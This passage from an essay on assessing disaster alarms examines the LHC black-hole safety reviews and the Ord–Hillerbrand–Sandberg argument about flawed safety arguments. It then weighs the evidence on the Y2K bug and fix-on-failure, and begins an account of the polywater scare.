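The 1999 reviewers had been even more confident about black holes. By their rough calculation, RHIC was so far from making one that they saw no point in refining the numbers, and they called a dangerous accelerator "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Francesco Calogero, an Italian theoretical physicist who was uneasy about the strangelet reviews, agreed that simple calculations settled the black hole question.

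The calculations assumed that space has only three dimensions. In 2001 Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas argued that the LHC might make black holes if space had extra dimensions, and Giddings suggested a rate of one per second. Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg made similar predictions at about the same time. CERN's 2003 review accepted that black holes would appear if these theories were right, but argued that they would evaporate at once.

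Some theorists then questioned evaporation. The mathematician Adam Helfer wrote in 2003 that the prediction depended on dubious assumptions. In 2004 William Unruh, who had helped establish the theory, and Ralf Schützhold wrote that it "remains an open question" whether real black holes emit Hawking radiation. Wagner cited their paper against CERN. Unruh told *The New York Times* that the critics had missed his point and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Still, CERN could no longer treat evaporation as beyond dispute, and in 2008 Giddings and Mangano supplied the argument from white dwarfs and neutron stars.

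Johnson presents this history as a series of abandoned arguments and infers that the 2008 version was too new to rely on. He is right that the first argument failed as a promise about future machines. But the evaporation argument did not fail. Most physicists still accepted it, and Giddings and Mangano kept it as their first safeguard while asking what would happen if it were wrong. They added a second safeguard because someone had questioned the first, as careful reviewers should.

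His complaint about the official wording is stronger. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was no risk "of any significance". CERN's safety review, which drew on their paper, said that the black holes presented no conceivable danger, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee then called the review "proof" and said it excluded any possibility of danger. The claim became more certain at each stage without any new evidence. (Johnson also faults the committee for citing the Sun's survival, but Giddings and Mangano did use it, against electrically charged black holes.)

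### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

However carefully reviewers word their conclusion, they may have made a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how to allow for this. A safety argument is either sound or flawed, so the probability of disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster and sound) + P(disaster and flawed)

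The probability that two things are both true is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. With a vertical bar for "given", this becomes

P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report supplies only P(disaster | sound). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a report puts this at one in a billion, that there is one chance in a thousand that its argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed there is one chance in a thousand of disaster. Then

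P(disaster) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The result is about one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so the result would be almost the same if the report's figure had been zero.

When the stated risk is close to zero, an undiscovered mistake could mean the true risk is much higher, but there is almost no room for it to be lower. The correction for such mistakes matters only for tiny probabilities. If the stated chance of an accident is 10%, adding one in a million makes no practical difference.

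To estimate how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues started with retractions. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers per 100,000, and one statistical model suggested the rate would be between 100 and 1,000 per 100,000 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Between 1982 and 2002, 62% of retractions were for honest errors. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted. Other studies found dose errors in 1 to 2% of hospital drug administrations, and errors in about 11% of statistical results sampled from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

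These are weak guides to theoretical physics, as Ord and colleagues partly concede when they say that the hard sciences may be less prone to error. Most rounding errors would not overturn a paper's conclusion either. Their examples from physics are more relevant. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the reactions of one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The CERN strangelet paper needed about 30 steps to reach its limit, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The RHIC reviews had also counted the Earth's survival as evidence without allowing for the fact that nobody could have observed its destruction. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom corrected this in 2005, five years after RHIC started running. Their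 new limit on the risk was 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake had not hidden a large danger.

That outcome bears on the number in the formula that is hardest to estimate, the probability of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it is. In their example, people would accept a project only if it caused fewer than 1,000 deaths on average. If the LHC's safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15% to meet that standard. They think it unwise to assume this without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety assessment should not end with CERN's 2008 report.

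But even if the white dwarf calculation were wrong, a disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right size and black holes that neither evaporated nor kept an electric charge. Physicists had separate reasons to doubt each of these conditions, so a figure well below 0.15% seems defensible for that kind of mistake. It is harder to defend for a mistake in fundamental theory, which could undermine several of those reasons at once.

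Ord and colleagues accept that further arguments can reduce the problem. If a second argument independently reaches the same conclusion, the reassurance fails only when both are flawed. Suppose each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. If the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both arguments are flawed is one in a million, and the second term of the formula falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹. Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for building their case this way, relying first on evaporation, then on electric charge if that argument fails, and on dense stars if both fail.

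The layers are only partly independent. One surprise in quantum theory could affect both evaporation and the loss of charge. Telescope observations of stars are a different kind of evidence, but physicists still need a theory of gravity to interpret them, and Kent points out that the strangelet limits also depend on theory. Some of the observations also share a source. Johnson notes that Giddings and Mangano cite a single 2007 paper for five of their eight white dwarfs. The extra arguments therefore shrink the second term by less than they would if they were independent, though probably still by a large factor.

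### What the courts were asked to do

Opponents of the LHC also went to court. In 2008 a plaintiff sued CERN in Switzerland, and the court dismissed the case because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity there. Opponents also asked the German courts to make the government use its CERN membership to stop the collider from running at full power. That action had failed by early 2009, when an appeal was before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights received a request for emergency measures and refused it in a short email that gave no reasons.

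In their Hawaii case, Wagner and Sancho argued that an American environmental law required the US government, which helped to pay for the LHC, to prepare an environmental impact statement first. Judge Helen Gillmor ruled that the American contribution was too small a part of the project to give her court jurisdiction. She wrote that the debate "is of concern to more than just the physicists", but thought it belonged in politics. According to Johnson, a victory would have brought only a pause while officials wrote the statement.

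These courts did not decide whether the LHC was safe, so the failed lawsuits are not evidence that it was. American judges rarely stop an activity because it might cause harm, but Johnson found a precedent for doing so. In 1946 a federal appeals court sided with a railway seeking to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing the pillars that held up its mine. A landslide onto a passing train was unlikely, but the judges wrote that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Taken literally, that rule would let anyone with a frightening theory halt an experiment, and Johnson himself worries about letting frivolous objectors control judges.

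He proposed that judges who cannot follow the science examine the scientists instead. They could ask how new the theory is, how many assumptions the argument needs, and what would happen to a physicist who disagreed. He thought a disaster unlikely and took no position on whether a court should stop the LHC.

### Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Johnson's main worry about the reviewers was that their careers and their laboratory depended on the machine. CERN described its 2003 panel as independent, though one of the six members worked there. Five physicists from CERN's theory division wrote the 2008 review. Giddings had no post at CERN while he worked on the black hole paper, but the laboratory had already granted him a visiting position, which he held in 2009. CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed the paper before the public or most other physicists could see it. Particle physicists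 also remembered 1993, when the US Congress cancelled a larger collider in Texas after spending $2 billion, and many of their colleagues lost their jobs.

Calogero, an insider who shared part of this concern, wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had discussed RHIC with seemed to care more about public relations than about presenting the facts objectively. He thanked several of them without naming them, so that nobody would link them to the view that RHIC might be dangerous.

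In Johnson's history of the dispute, the physicists mostly responded with arguments about physics, and more or less held that only particle physicists had the training to judge the question. Britain's Institute of Physics and the particle physics division of the American Physical Society both endorsed CERN's review. CERN asked Hermann Nicolai, of a Max Planck institute in Germany, to comment on Rössler's paper, and he found its argument invalid and inconsistent. Some physicists also insulted the critics, including John Ellis, an author of the 2008 review, who called them "nuts". He told CERN staff that the best answer was to get the LHC working, and that everyone would then know within weeks that the review was right. That was a bad argument, because a slow-growing black hole would not be noticeable for thousands of years.

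Giddings and Mangano replied to Plaga within 19 days. They said he had applied a formula inconsistently, which he denied. They did not answer his second argument, that black holes smaller than they had assumed might pass through white dwarfs. However, his first argument used a model that Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms had published in 2002, and in 2009 Casadio, Harms and Sergio Fabi argued that the LHC did not pose the danger Plaga had inferred from it.

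Reviewers with a stake in the outcome can still calculate correctly, and these reviewers would have died with everyone else if they had been wrong, but the shared danger gives little protection against honest wishful thinking. The two mistakes of 1999 both made RHIC look safer than the figures justified. Kent mistakenly doubled one of the Brookhaven risk limits, which made RHIC look more dangerous, and corrected the error in 2015 after Johnson queried the number. Three errors are too few to prove anything, but each favoured the case its author was making. CERN did help to fund Kent's critique, though, so its funding did not always secure agreement.

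### What the outsiders contributed

The campaigners' main contribution was to make the laboratories explain themselves. Wagner's letter led indirectly to Brookhaven's review, and questions from the press and the public led CERN to set up its 2007 safety group. Giddings said he worked on the black hole paper because his earlier prediction had raised so many questions. Without that pressure, physicists might not have worked out so thoroughly what a stable black hole would do to a white dwarf.

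Specialists found the errors, not the campaigners. Kent found the mistake in the strangelet limits, theorists working on extra dimensions undermined the first black hole argument, and Unruh and Helfer questioned the second. Of these, only Kent was writing about collider safety. Rössler, one of the campaigners, attempted a calculation that suggested the Earth might be gone a little more than five years after the first full-energy collisions, but the LHC has now run for much longer than that.

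Kent recommended that laboratories agree on an acceptable risk in advance, start studying the risks long before a machine is ready, and involve experts with no stake in it. CERN's 2008 review followed little of this advice. Its physics was much better than that of the 1999 reviews, but it came out only months before the LHC was due to start, and CERN physicists wrote it.

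## The Y2K bug: comparing those who prepared with those who did not

In the late 1990s many people feared that computers would fail in large numbers on 1 January 2000 because their programs stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on checks and repairs, and very little went wrong. People still dispute whether the repairs were the reason. Physicists could check the collider alarms against cosmic rays, but the Y2K (short for "year 2000") alarm had no similar natural comparison. Much of the evidence therefore comes from comparing the organisations and countries that prepared thoroughly with those that hardly prepared.

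### One fault, three alarms

To work out someone's age, a program subtracts the year of birth from the current year. Bowen (2015), who began a computing degree in 1989, used himself as the example. He was born in 1970, so in 1995 a program with two-digit years got his age right:

95 − 70 = 25

In 2000 the same program would calculate

00 − 70 = −70

In 2000, a program that stored years as two digits might stop with an error when calculating the age of a man born in 1970, or carry on as if he were minus 70 years old. Some programs went wrong long before then. In 1992, Mary Bandar of Winona, in the United States, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds. She was 104, but the computer stored her birth year as 88 and calculated her age as 92 − 88 = 4. The story comes from *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017), a lecture by a software engineer who had led the consulting firm Deloitte's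 international Y2K work.

Two-digit years also caused errors in comparisons between dates. A bank card that expired in 00 could look as if it had expired in 1900. Programmers had adopted the short form when storage was expensive and they kept records on punched cards with 80 columns. Few expected their programs to last for decades. To repair a program, they could widen every date to four digits, or have the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019 and everything else as the 1900s. Either repair was simple, but finding every place where a program used a date and then testing the result was expensive.

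People often merge three different alarms about the Y2K bug. Programmers raised the earliest, which was that many programs would make mistakes. According to *The Millennium Bug* (Anderson, 1999), computer science students at Cambridge had been hearing about it since the mid-1970s. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at the university, first came across the problem in 1986 while working for a British bank that was installing new accounting software. His boss warned that the software used two-digit years and would start to fail in 1999, beginning with 180-day deposits. Senior managers refused to consider a change, the boss resigned, and the bank eventually spent a very large sum on repairs.

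Economists, politicians and market analysts raised a second alarm, that the failures would badly disrupt the economy. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Yardeni (1998) took as his motto "Prepare for the worst. Hope for the best." Robert Bennett, who chaired the US Senate's special committee on the problem, said in June 1998 that he did not know whether to expect "a bump in the road" or a major worldwide recession, as quoted in FindLaw's *Year 2000 Report*. Forrester, a research firm, predicted that 300 of the world's largest corporations would have serious failures in critical systems, according to Archives of IT. Most of these people were outsiders to programming, though forecasting a recession also takes some knowledge of economics.

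The third alarm was that civilisation would break down. Believers called this TEOTWAWKI, short for "the end of the world as we know it". Thomas attributes it to survivalist sects and some religious groups, and one of its best-known promoters was Gary North, a Christian fundamentalist writer. Their argument relied heavily on embedded systems, the chips inside lifts, pumps and power stations, which engineers often could not repair without scrapping the equipment.

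A few insiders came close to this view. Ed Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted gloom in his book *Time Bomb 2000* and later admitted that he might have been "going overboard", according to *When does the new millennium begin?*, a press report. John Koskinen, who ran the American government's Y2K effort, said in January 2000 that the world as we knew it would have ended if all work had stopped after early 1998. His claim is harder to test than North's because the work continued.

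Outsiders were also prominent among the sceptics. John Quiggin, an Australian economist, argued in the press in 1999 that the danger was greatly exaggerated. He was not a programmer, unlike many of the people who disagreed with him.

### What Cambridge University found

At a July 1998 seminar for Cambridge's departments and colleges, Anderson gave the following estimates of what the bug might do to Britain.

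| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Serious national disruption, such as a power cut of more than 48 hours or a failure of the banking system | 5% |
| Lesser but significant disruption, such as the loss of local utilities in some areas | 15% |
| Disruption caused indirectly by business failures abroad | 60% |
| No measurable damage to the economy | 20% |

Anderson meant the 5% only as an order of magnitude, a reason to make a contingency plan. He described his view as fairly typical of engineers working on the problem. If so, these engineers took economic trouble seriously but gave little support to the alarm about civilisation, since even Anderson's worst case did not come close to threatening it.

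Anderson had been more worried in 1996, when the possibility of chaos helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a wood-fired stove and a well. But he also had reason to doubt that computer failures would ruin companies. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies that sold backup computers had sponsored papers claiming that the average firm could not survive long without its machines. Then, in the early 1990s, an IRA bomb at Bishopsgate in London wiped out the systems of hundreds of firms. Some banks lost access to their data for days, yet no firm was reported to have gone out of business. The bombing was a better test of the claim than any argument about software, because the firms had actually lost their computers. But the damage was local, and the firms could still buy new machines from unaffected suppliers.

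The university then asked every department and college to list its systems and find out which would fail. Cambridge had more than a hundred departments and institutes, about thirty colleges that were run much like hotels, medical staff who treated patients, and laboratories with particle accelerators and gas turbines. Most systems were fine. Anderson sorted the rest into five groups:

1. Systems that someone could put right by resetting the date after New Year. Most were personal computers.
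2. Systems whose failure would not matter to their users. A 24-hour heart monitor would print the wrong date on its tape, but doctors relied on the report they wrote from the tape.
3. Instruments that researchers had built themselves, where a late repair would inconvenience nobody else.
4. Systems that would have failed without a software patch, which the manufacturer supplied in time. All the major equipment affected by the bug was in this group.
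5. Systems that nobody could patch, so the university replaced them. They included laboratory radiation counters, two systems for controlling access to buildings and three burglar alarms.

He found nothing in the last group whose failure would have caused a catastrophe. If an electronic door system had stopped working, for example, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary metal lock in half an hour. The returns probably overstated the problem, because some departments wanted to replace models of computer that others planned only to reset, and one asked for a new staffroom microwave.

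Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing about the bug. But he had set aside the fourth group, the expensive machines that manufacturers had already patched. Cambridge could have done very little without much harm because its suppliers had done a good deal. His audit therefore shows only that one more organisation's preparations added little, not that everyone's preparations together did. Nearly every later comparison has the same problem.

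Three weeks before the date, he published his findings and predicted that "while lots of things may break, few of them will matter much." He thought small firms that had done nothing had probably acted rationally. He still would not have been surprised if a big company had collapsed, and he expected some major industrial accidents around the world. Even this forecast turned out slightly too gloomy. (By then the well at his country house had broken, and he had not bothered to fix it.)

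### Countries and firms that did little

In the late 1990s, Anderson noticed that British companies such as BT and Unilever were spending nine-figure sums on the bug while similar companies in South Korea and the Czech Republic were doing nothing. Because they all used similar equipment, he reasoned that the two groups could not both be right. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, compared how those who prepared and those who did not had fared, and argued that most of the money had been wasted.

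By rough estimates, Australia had spent 12 billion Australian dollars preparing for Y2K, and the world as much as 500 billion US dollars. The US Commerce Department put American spending at about $100 billion, while the research firm Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Among industrial countries, Italy worried the experts most. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15% of Italians knew what the bug was. Poorer countries and much of eastern Europe mostly ignored the problem.

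The people who believed in the repairs had predicted trouble for those who neglected them. By November 1999 they were no longer very worried about the United States. *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (International Information Programs, 1999) records Koskinen's testimony that American power, telephone, financial and transport networks would get through the date change. But the same month Taskforce 2000, a British body set up to raise awareness, advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around New Year. When a UN-sponsored centre forecast only limited trouble worldwide, an analyst at Giga Information Group told Computerworld it was "ridiculous" to think that Italy and Spain were suddenly ready.

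Nothing serious happened in Italy or the other countries on the warning lists. Schools and small businesses that had made no preparations reopened in January with few problems. This surprised many people who had managed the repairs. Maggie Parent, who represented the bank Morgan Stanley Dean Witter in an international Y2K group, said, "We expected there to be some significant blowouts", according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

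Quiggin's opponents sometimes reply that Italy had fewer computers and so less to go wrong. He calls this absurd for a rich country where computers were everywhere. He adds that, on the usual account of the bug, countries still running old mainframe programs from the 1970s and 1980s should have been most at risk. His answer is persuasive for Italy but not for very poor countries, where the lack of trouble is weak evidence about the bug.

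A stronger objection is that Italy did more than its late start suggests. Thomas quotes figures from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a UN-sponsored body that used telephone lines as a rough measure of how much digital equipment each country had. In 1999 the United States spent about $195 per line on Y2K and Italy $97. Those figures make Italy look half as well prepared, but the United States had started years earlier. International Data Corporation, the research firm behind the estimates, put total American spending at $134 billion, or nearly $780 for each of the country's 172 million lines. If Italy spent almost all its money in 1999, it spent about an eighth as much per line as the United States. The true figure is probably between an eighth and a half, so Italy did prepare, though late and cheaply.

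Russia is an even less straightforward case. In the spring of 1999, Russian and Ukrainian systems for monitoring nuclear reactors were not ready for the date change. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that American and European organisations helped local engineers repair essential equipment, and that staff ran some power stations by hand.

### What 1999 should have shown

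Quiggin also argued that people could have known most of this before 1 January 2000. Many organisations began their financial year 2000 during 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle dates in 2000 months early. Gartner had estimated that 35% of all Y2K failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many afterwards. Quiggin knew of no reported failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for critical failures in 2000 was zero, even if everyone had stopped repairing systems.

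The evidence from 1999 was good, but it does not support quite so strong a conclusion. Even if three independent critical failures had been expected that year, there would have been a 5% chance of seeing none. The absence of critical failures in 1999 was therefore compatible with five or six in 2000, though hardly with hundreds. Most of the programs tested were also financial. A pump controller has no financial year that could trigger an early failure, and Gartner expected a separate spike in failures of embedded systems. Many of the programs that passed had already been repaired, although Quiggin points out that some of the organisations were poorly prepared.

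Some systems failed in 1999. That December, card terminals across Britain that looked four working days ahead began rejecting valid cards, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales. The failure was a nuisance for shops but came nowhere near causing a recession.

Acting on this evidence would not have saved most of the money. Only about a quarter of American spending took place in 1999, according to International Data Corporation. Quiggin concedes that by the time politicians took an interest in the late 1990s, there was no longer a cheap way to make every system compliant.

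### The case for fix on failure

Fix on failure means repairing a computer system when it fails instead of checking it beforehand. In 1999, Quiggin recommended it for most systems, and a vigorous repair effort for the few that were critical and had to run continuously, such as an aeroplane's navigation system.

He argued that organisations already lived with unreliable software. Where failure was intolerable, engineers built independent backups or arranged for equipment to fail safely, such as level crossing gates that drop when the power goes off. Dates had always caused errors, especially in leap years, so a competent designer would not make anything vital depend on one. This applied even more to embedded chips, because replacing a battery could reset the clock, and any device that depended critically on the date would already have failed. The failures would also be spread over time, since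 programs that handled dates further in the future would fail sooner.

Whether checking is worthwhile depends on what it costs, how likely a fault is, and how much damage an unexpected failure would do. It pays when

cost of checking one system < chance of a fault × extra cost of letting it fail

The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, the small computers that run production lines. About 10% used dates, and 4% of those had a problem with the year 2000, so about three controllers, or one in 250, were faulty. Checking them all was therefore worthwhile if one failure would cost at least 250 times as much as one check. That may well have been true for Kraft, which had to destroy any food that might have been undercooked, but it was not true of low-stakes equipment such as a staffroom microwave.

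Fix on failure works badly in three kinds of case, one of which is when a failure causes sudden damage. On 31 December 1996 an aluminium smelter shut down because its control program could not handle the 366th day of a leap year, and the shutdown damaged equipment. Operators at a sister plant heard about it in time to override the program by hand, which saved millions of dollars. This case counts against Quiggin's inference, from the lack of publicity, that earlier leap years caused only trivial problems.

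Another difficulty arises when many systems fail together. A software engineer who had worked on medical laboratory systems raised this in reply to Quiggin's 25-year retrospective. Laboratories handle many samples that soon spoil, some of them urgent, so if their instruments had all failed at once, the delay could have harmed patients before anyone cleared the backlog.

The hardest case is an error that nobody notices. A computer program used by nine British hospitals began miscalculating the ages of pregnant women in January 2000, after working correctly for ten years. More than 150 women received wrong results from screening for Down's syndrome, and some at high risk were told that they needed no further tests. Nobody found the error until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Quiggin's exception for critical systems that run continuously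 would probably not have covered this program, which only had to calculate a risk from an age. But a national programme of checks also failed to catch the error, so it is not a clear argument for spending more on checks.

### Why so many organisations chose to check everything

Quiggin attributes the overspending mainly to incentives inside organisations. A manager who argued for fix on failure would get little credit for the money saved and a great deal of blame if anything broke. Having everything checked protected a manager, because if nothing happened he could say that the checks had worked, and the prevention paradox made that claim hard to refute. The threat of lawsuits strengthened these incentives, particularly in the United States, where juries are unsympathetic to companies that knowingly take a small risk. Quiggin thinks this helps to explain why the panic was largely confined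 to English-speaking countries, whose legal systems are similar.

Thomas, who defends the repairs, describes some of the same pressures. By 1997 most audit firms had told clients that auditors could not approve their accounts without proof that their critical systems were ready. Some suppliers took advantage by refusing to certify equipment they knew had never contained a clock, which forced customers to buy replacements. Another programmer who answered Quiggin's retrospective remembered filling in a compliance report for a calculator program that did not use the date.

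Once preparations were under way, reassurance also attracted little attention. Anderson's warnings in 1997 and 1998 got huge coverage, but journalists found his later reassurance boring.

These incentives would have led organisations to overspend whether the danger was large or small, so they don't show how large it was. Many of the defenders had sold or managed the repairs, and Quiggin had been a public sceptic before 2000, so both sides had a stake in the answer. Anderson is the most useful witness because he had given warnings and then changed his mind after looking at the systems.

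### Whether the prepared protected the unprepared

The most important reply to Quiggin is that the unprepared benefited from other people's work. A writer in The Conversation argued that software companies sent patches all over the world, so those who prepared also protected those who did not. Thomas adds that better tools eventually cut the cost of repairs from $1–2 per line of business code in 1996 to a few pennies, which let late starters catch up.

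Umpleby, a management scientist, heard a more specific explanation for Italy at a conference of Y2K managers in January 2000. When Italy's coordinator finally contacted the main utilities, they told him, "It's been fixed." Multinational companies that depended on the utilities had apparently been working with them for some time without telling the government. Only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads on power, water and gas networks, so a few companies could deal with much of the danger. This account is plausible but second-hand, and Umpleby says only that it "seems" to be the explanation.

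Quiggin gives two answers to the claim that patches and information from abroad saved the countries that prepared less. If engineers had to check enormous numbers of individual devices, as the official account held, such help could not have saved any country. And if waiting for others did work, Australia should have waited too.

His first answer is a good objection to what officials said before 2000. But officials may have been wrong about individual devices and right about large central systems, where a single patch could protect thousands of users. His second answer works as advice to Australia, a small country that could have let larger ones go first, but not as advice to everybody, since someone had to write the patches. It also grants for the sake of argument that the unprepared were protected, and if they were, the fact that they avoided serious trouble is weak evidence that the bug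 was harmless.

Better evidence comes from people whose systems were not patched. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem's *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) lists several cases, though the committee had not verified each report. Some American shops had not installed a free upgrade to their card-payment software, and their customers were charged more than once. A small trucking firm in Portland had not upgraded its accounting program and could not access its accounts. In Italy, courts in Naples and Venice had computer failures, a court system in Bari erased its data for 1999, and twenty small towns reported problems. In France, more than 15% of small businesses had malfunctions in their finance, personnel or production systems.

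If these reports are roughly right, both sides were partly correct. Unrepaired programs went wrong quite often, as the programmers had predicted, but owners usually fixed them without much damage, as Quiggin had predicted. These cases don't show how a bank or national power grid would have fared without repairs, because hardly any went unrepaired.

The Senate committee also argued that many failures went unreported, since companies and governments had no reason to publicize them. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents to the international centre, although reliable news services had found some in several of them. This is good evidence that there were more failures than the public thought, but it doesn't support the larger alarms, because a government could not have hidden an economic collapse. Quiggin also cited unnoticed failures, but he used them to argue that companies could safely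 fix a problem on failure if they could repair it without customers noticing. In surveys before 2000, more than 70% of American companies said they had already had Y2K problems, and the public had noticed almost none of them.

Some organisations also avoided trouble on the night by shutting down equipment, running it manually or keeping extra staff ready. Umpleby mentions one report that electricity use on New Year's Eve was only a third of normal, so other power stations could easily have covered for one that failed. These precautions were far cheaper than checking every device, and they made it safer to fix devices only after they failed.

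### What the tests would have predicted without repairs

Engineers could also set a system's clock forward before repairing it. This avoids most of the trouble with comparing countries, because it shows what the system would do without repairs.

Some of the results were alarming. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at a car plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear reactor's computers shut it down when its operators tested the new date. The British defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. BP's oil platforms had an error that would have caused significant disruption. The company reportedly said that finding it justified the whole programme, but Thomas heard this from the consultants who found it.

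These tests are strong evidence that some repairs were worthwhile. After such examples, and after hearing from the programmers, Quiggin agreed in the retrospective *Y2K* that the repairs had been a success for large organisations with critical systems that needed correct dates. But he complained that the same approach had wasted time and money nearly everywhere else. This disagreement is smaller than the usual one over whether the bug was a hoax or a catastrophe that engineers narrowly prevented.

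Lists of dangerous faults don't show how many systems passed. The Senate committee gave one of the few overall figures. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips to fail. After more testing in the last three months of 1999, the estimate fell to 0.001%. Thomas mentions an oil company with more than 40,000 microprocessors on its offshore platforms. About 800 to 1,200 of them would have failed at the earlier rate, and probably none at the later one.

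Even a very low rate could matter if the faulty chip controlled something vital, and Kraft's rate for whole controllers was much higher than 0.001%. But the alarm about civilisation depended on chips failing everywhere at once, and the tests suggested that almost none would. The chips had never been as vulnerable as people thought, so repairs were not the reason.

The committee still judged the spending justified, because in 1998 and early 1999 the risks of doing nothing had looked too serious. That argument rests on what people knew at the time, so it can be right even if most of the repairs turned out to be unnecessary. It supports the early spending better than the late spending, because Cambridge had its returns early in 1999, and by the end of that year several dates on which experts had predicted widespread failures had passed quietly.

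The spending also let companies replace old equipment and learn what systems they owned, though they would have made some of those purchases a few years later anyway. Repairs occasionally caused new failures. A faulty fix left the Pentagon unable to process satellite intelligence for two and a half hours on the night of the rollover.

### A verdict on each alarm

The programmers' alarm was correct. Two-digit years made programs fail before, during and after January 2000, and would have made many more fail without repairs. The repairs averted some of the harm in large organisations whose critical systems depended on dates.

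The economic alarm was overblown as people still expressed it in 1999, when they expected serious trouble for small firms and for countries that had started late. It is still unclear whether there would have been a recession if nobody had repaired anything. Banks and large companies did enough work, early enough, that it could have made a difference, and the tests are independent evidence that there would have been some serious failures without it. But Bishopsgate and the mild failures in unrepaired systems suggest that businesses would have coped better than Yardeni and Forrester feared. A few costly months seem more likely than a long depression, though nobody has the data to put a probability on it.

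The alarm that the bug threatened civilisation was vastly overblown. It depended on mass failures of embedded chips, which testing had all but ruled out before 2000, and on failures spreading from one system to the next. Thomas, who believes the repairs were essential, agrees that systems turned out to be less tightly connected than people had feared.

Better records could have settled much of the dispute about the economy. Large organisations could have listed every fault they found and, before repairing it, asked someone with no stake in the work to estimate what the fault would have done. They could have left a random sample of unimportant systems unrepaired and counted the failures. A survey in early 2000 could have compared small firms using the same software, some of which had installed patches and some of which had not. Governments did none of this. Australia's official account of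 its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long and did not weigh the costs against the benefits. Many organisations refused to share what they had found, and by March 2000 the Senate committee and the international centre had closed.

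## Four predictions that events or experiments refuted

Four other alarms were tested more clearly than Y2K was, and all four were wrong, each for a different reason. Chemists analysed a supposed new form of water, and aircraft flew through the smoke of burning oil wells. The other two alarms were forecasts, one of an earthquake on a given date and one of a famine with a given decade and death toll.

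### Polywater

In the 1960s Boris Deryaguin's group at a Moscow chemistry institute reported that water vapour condensing in very narrow glass tubes formed a liquid that was denser than ordinary water and boiled at a higher temperature. Other scientists later named it polywater because they thought its molecules had linked into a polymer. Time's *Unnatural Water* described the recipe as surprisingly simple. A researcher put the tubes in a bowl, pumped out the air, let in water vapour and waited two or three days. But the supply at the time would have filled little more than a thimble.

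Many chemists doubted the reports until 27 June 1969. That day, according to Distillations, *Science* published what looked like proof from spectroscopy, which identifies a substance by the light it absorbs. The American team included Ellis Lippincott, a spectroscopist, and Robert Stromberg of the National Bureau of Standards.

F. J. Donahoe, a physicist at Wilkes College in Pennsylvania, accepted the finding and asked what would happen if polywater escaped. In a letter to *Nature* that year, he called it potentially "the most dangerous material on earth". He wanted chemists to treat it like the deadliest virus until someone had shown it was safe, according to Atlas Obscura's *Polywater, the Soviet Scientific Secret That Made the World Gulp*. His reasoning resembled the strangelet fear. If polywater was the more stable form, a speck of it might act like a seed crystal, with ordinary water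 molecules locking onto it and becoming polywater. Donahoe thought that once such seeds had spread through the soil, nobody could recover them, and the Earth might end up as a "reasonable facsimile of Venus". As Slate (2013) points out, Kurt Vonnegut had already imagined almost the same disaster in his 1963 novel *Cat's Cradle*, in which a form of ice that is solid at room temperature falls into the sea and freezes all the water on Earth.

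Donahoe was barely an outsider, since he was a scientist writing in a leading journal, but he was not one of the researchers who had reported making polywater. His letter had a large effect on the public, and The Skeptic's *Nothing but a Dirty Film?* suggests that the press would probably have lost interest without it.

Lippincott thought the danger slight, Stromberg thought the fears illogical, and several scientists wrote replies to *Nature*. There was also a good argument against the danger. If polywater was more stable than water and could convert it on contact, the oceans should have turned into polywater long ago, because water has been seeping through fine pores in silica rock for billions of years. The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar point by joking that if polywater existed, there would be an animal that drank water, excreted polywater and lived on the energy released. Like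 the cosmic-ray argument, the ocean argument relies on the same conditions having long existed in nature without causing the disaster. It also counts against the existence of polywater.

Other scientists doubted that the substance was real. In September 1969 a chemical physicist who had studied water for many years told Physics Today that silicates might have contaminated the samples during preparation. Lippincott's team had looked for contamination and found only traces, which they wrongly thought too small to explain their results. Deryaguin's own group later examined its material with an electron probe and found silicon or other impurities in even the cleanest samples. Physics Today's *Anomalous water* reports that Deryaguin then agreed with his former opponents that the impurities explained everything, and by 1973 he had said so in *Nature*.

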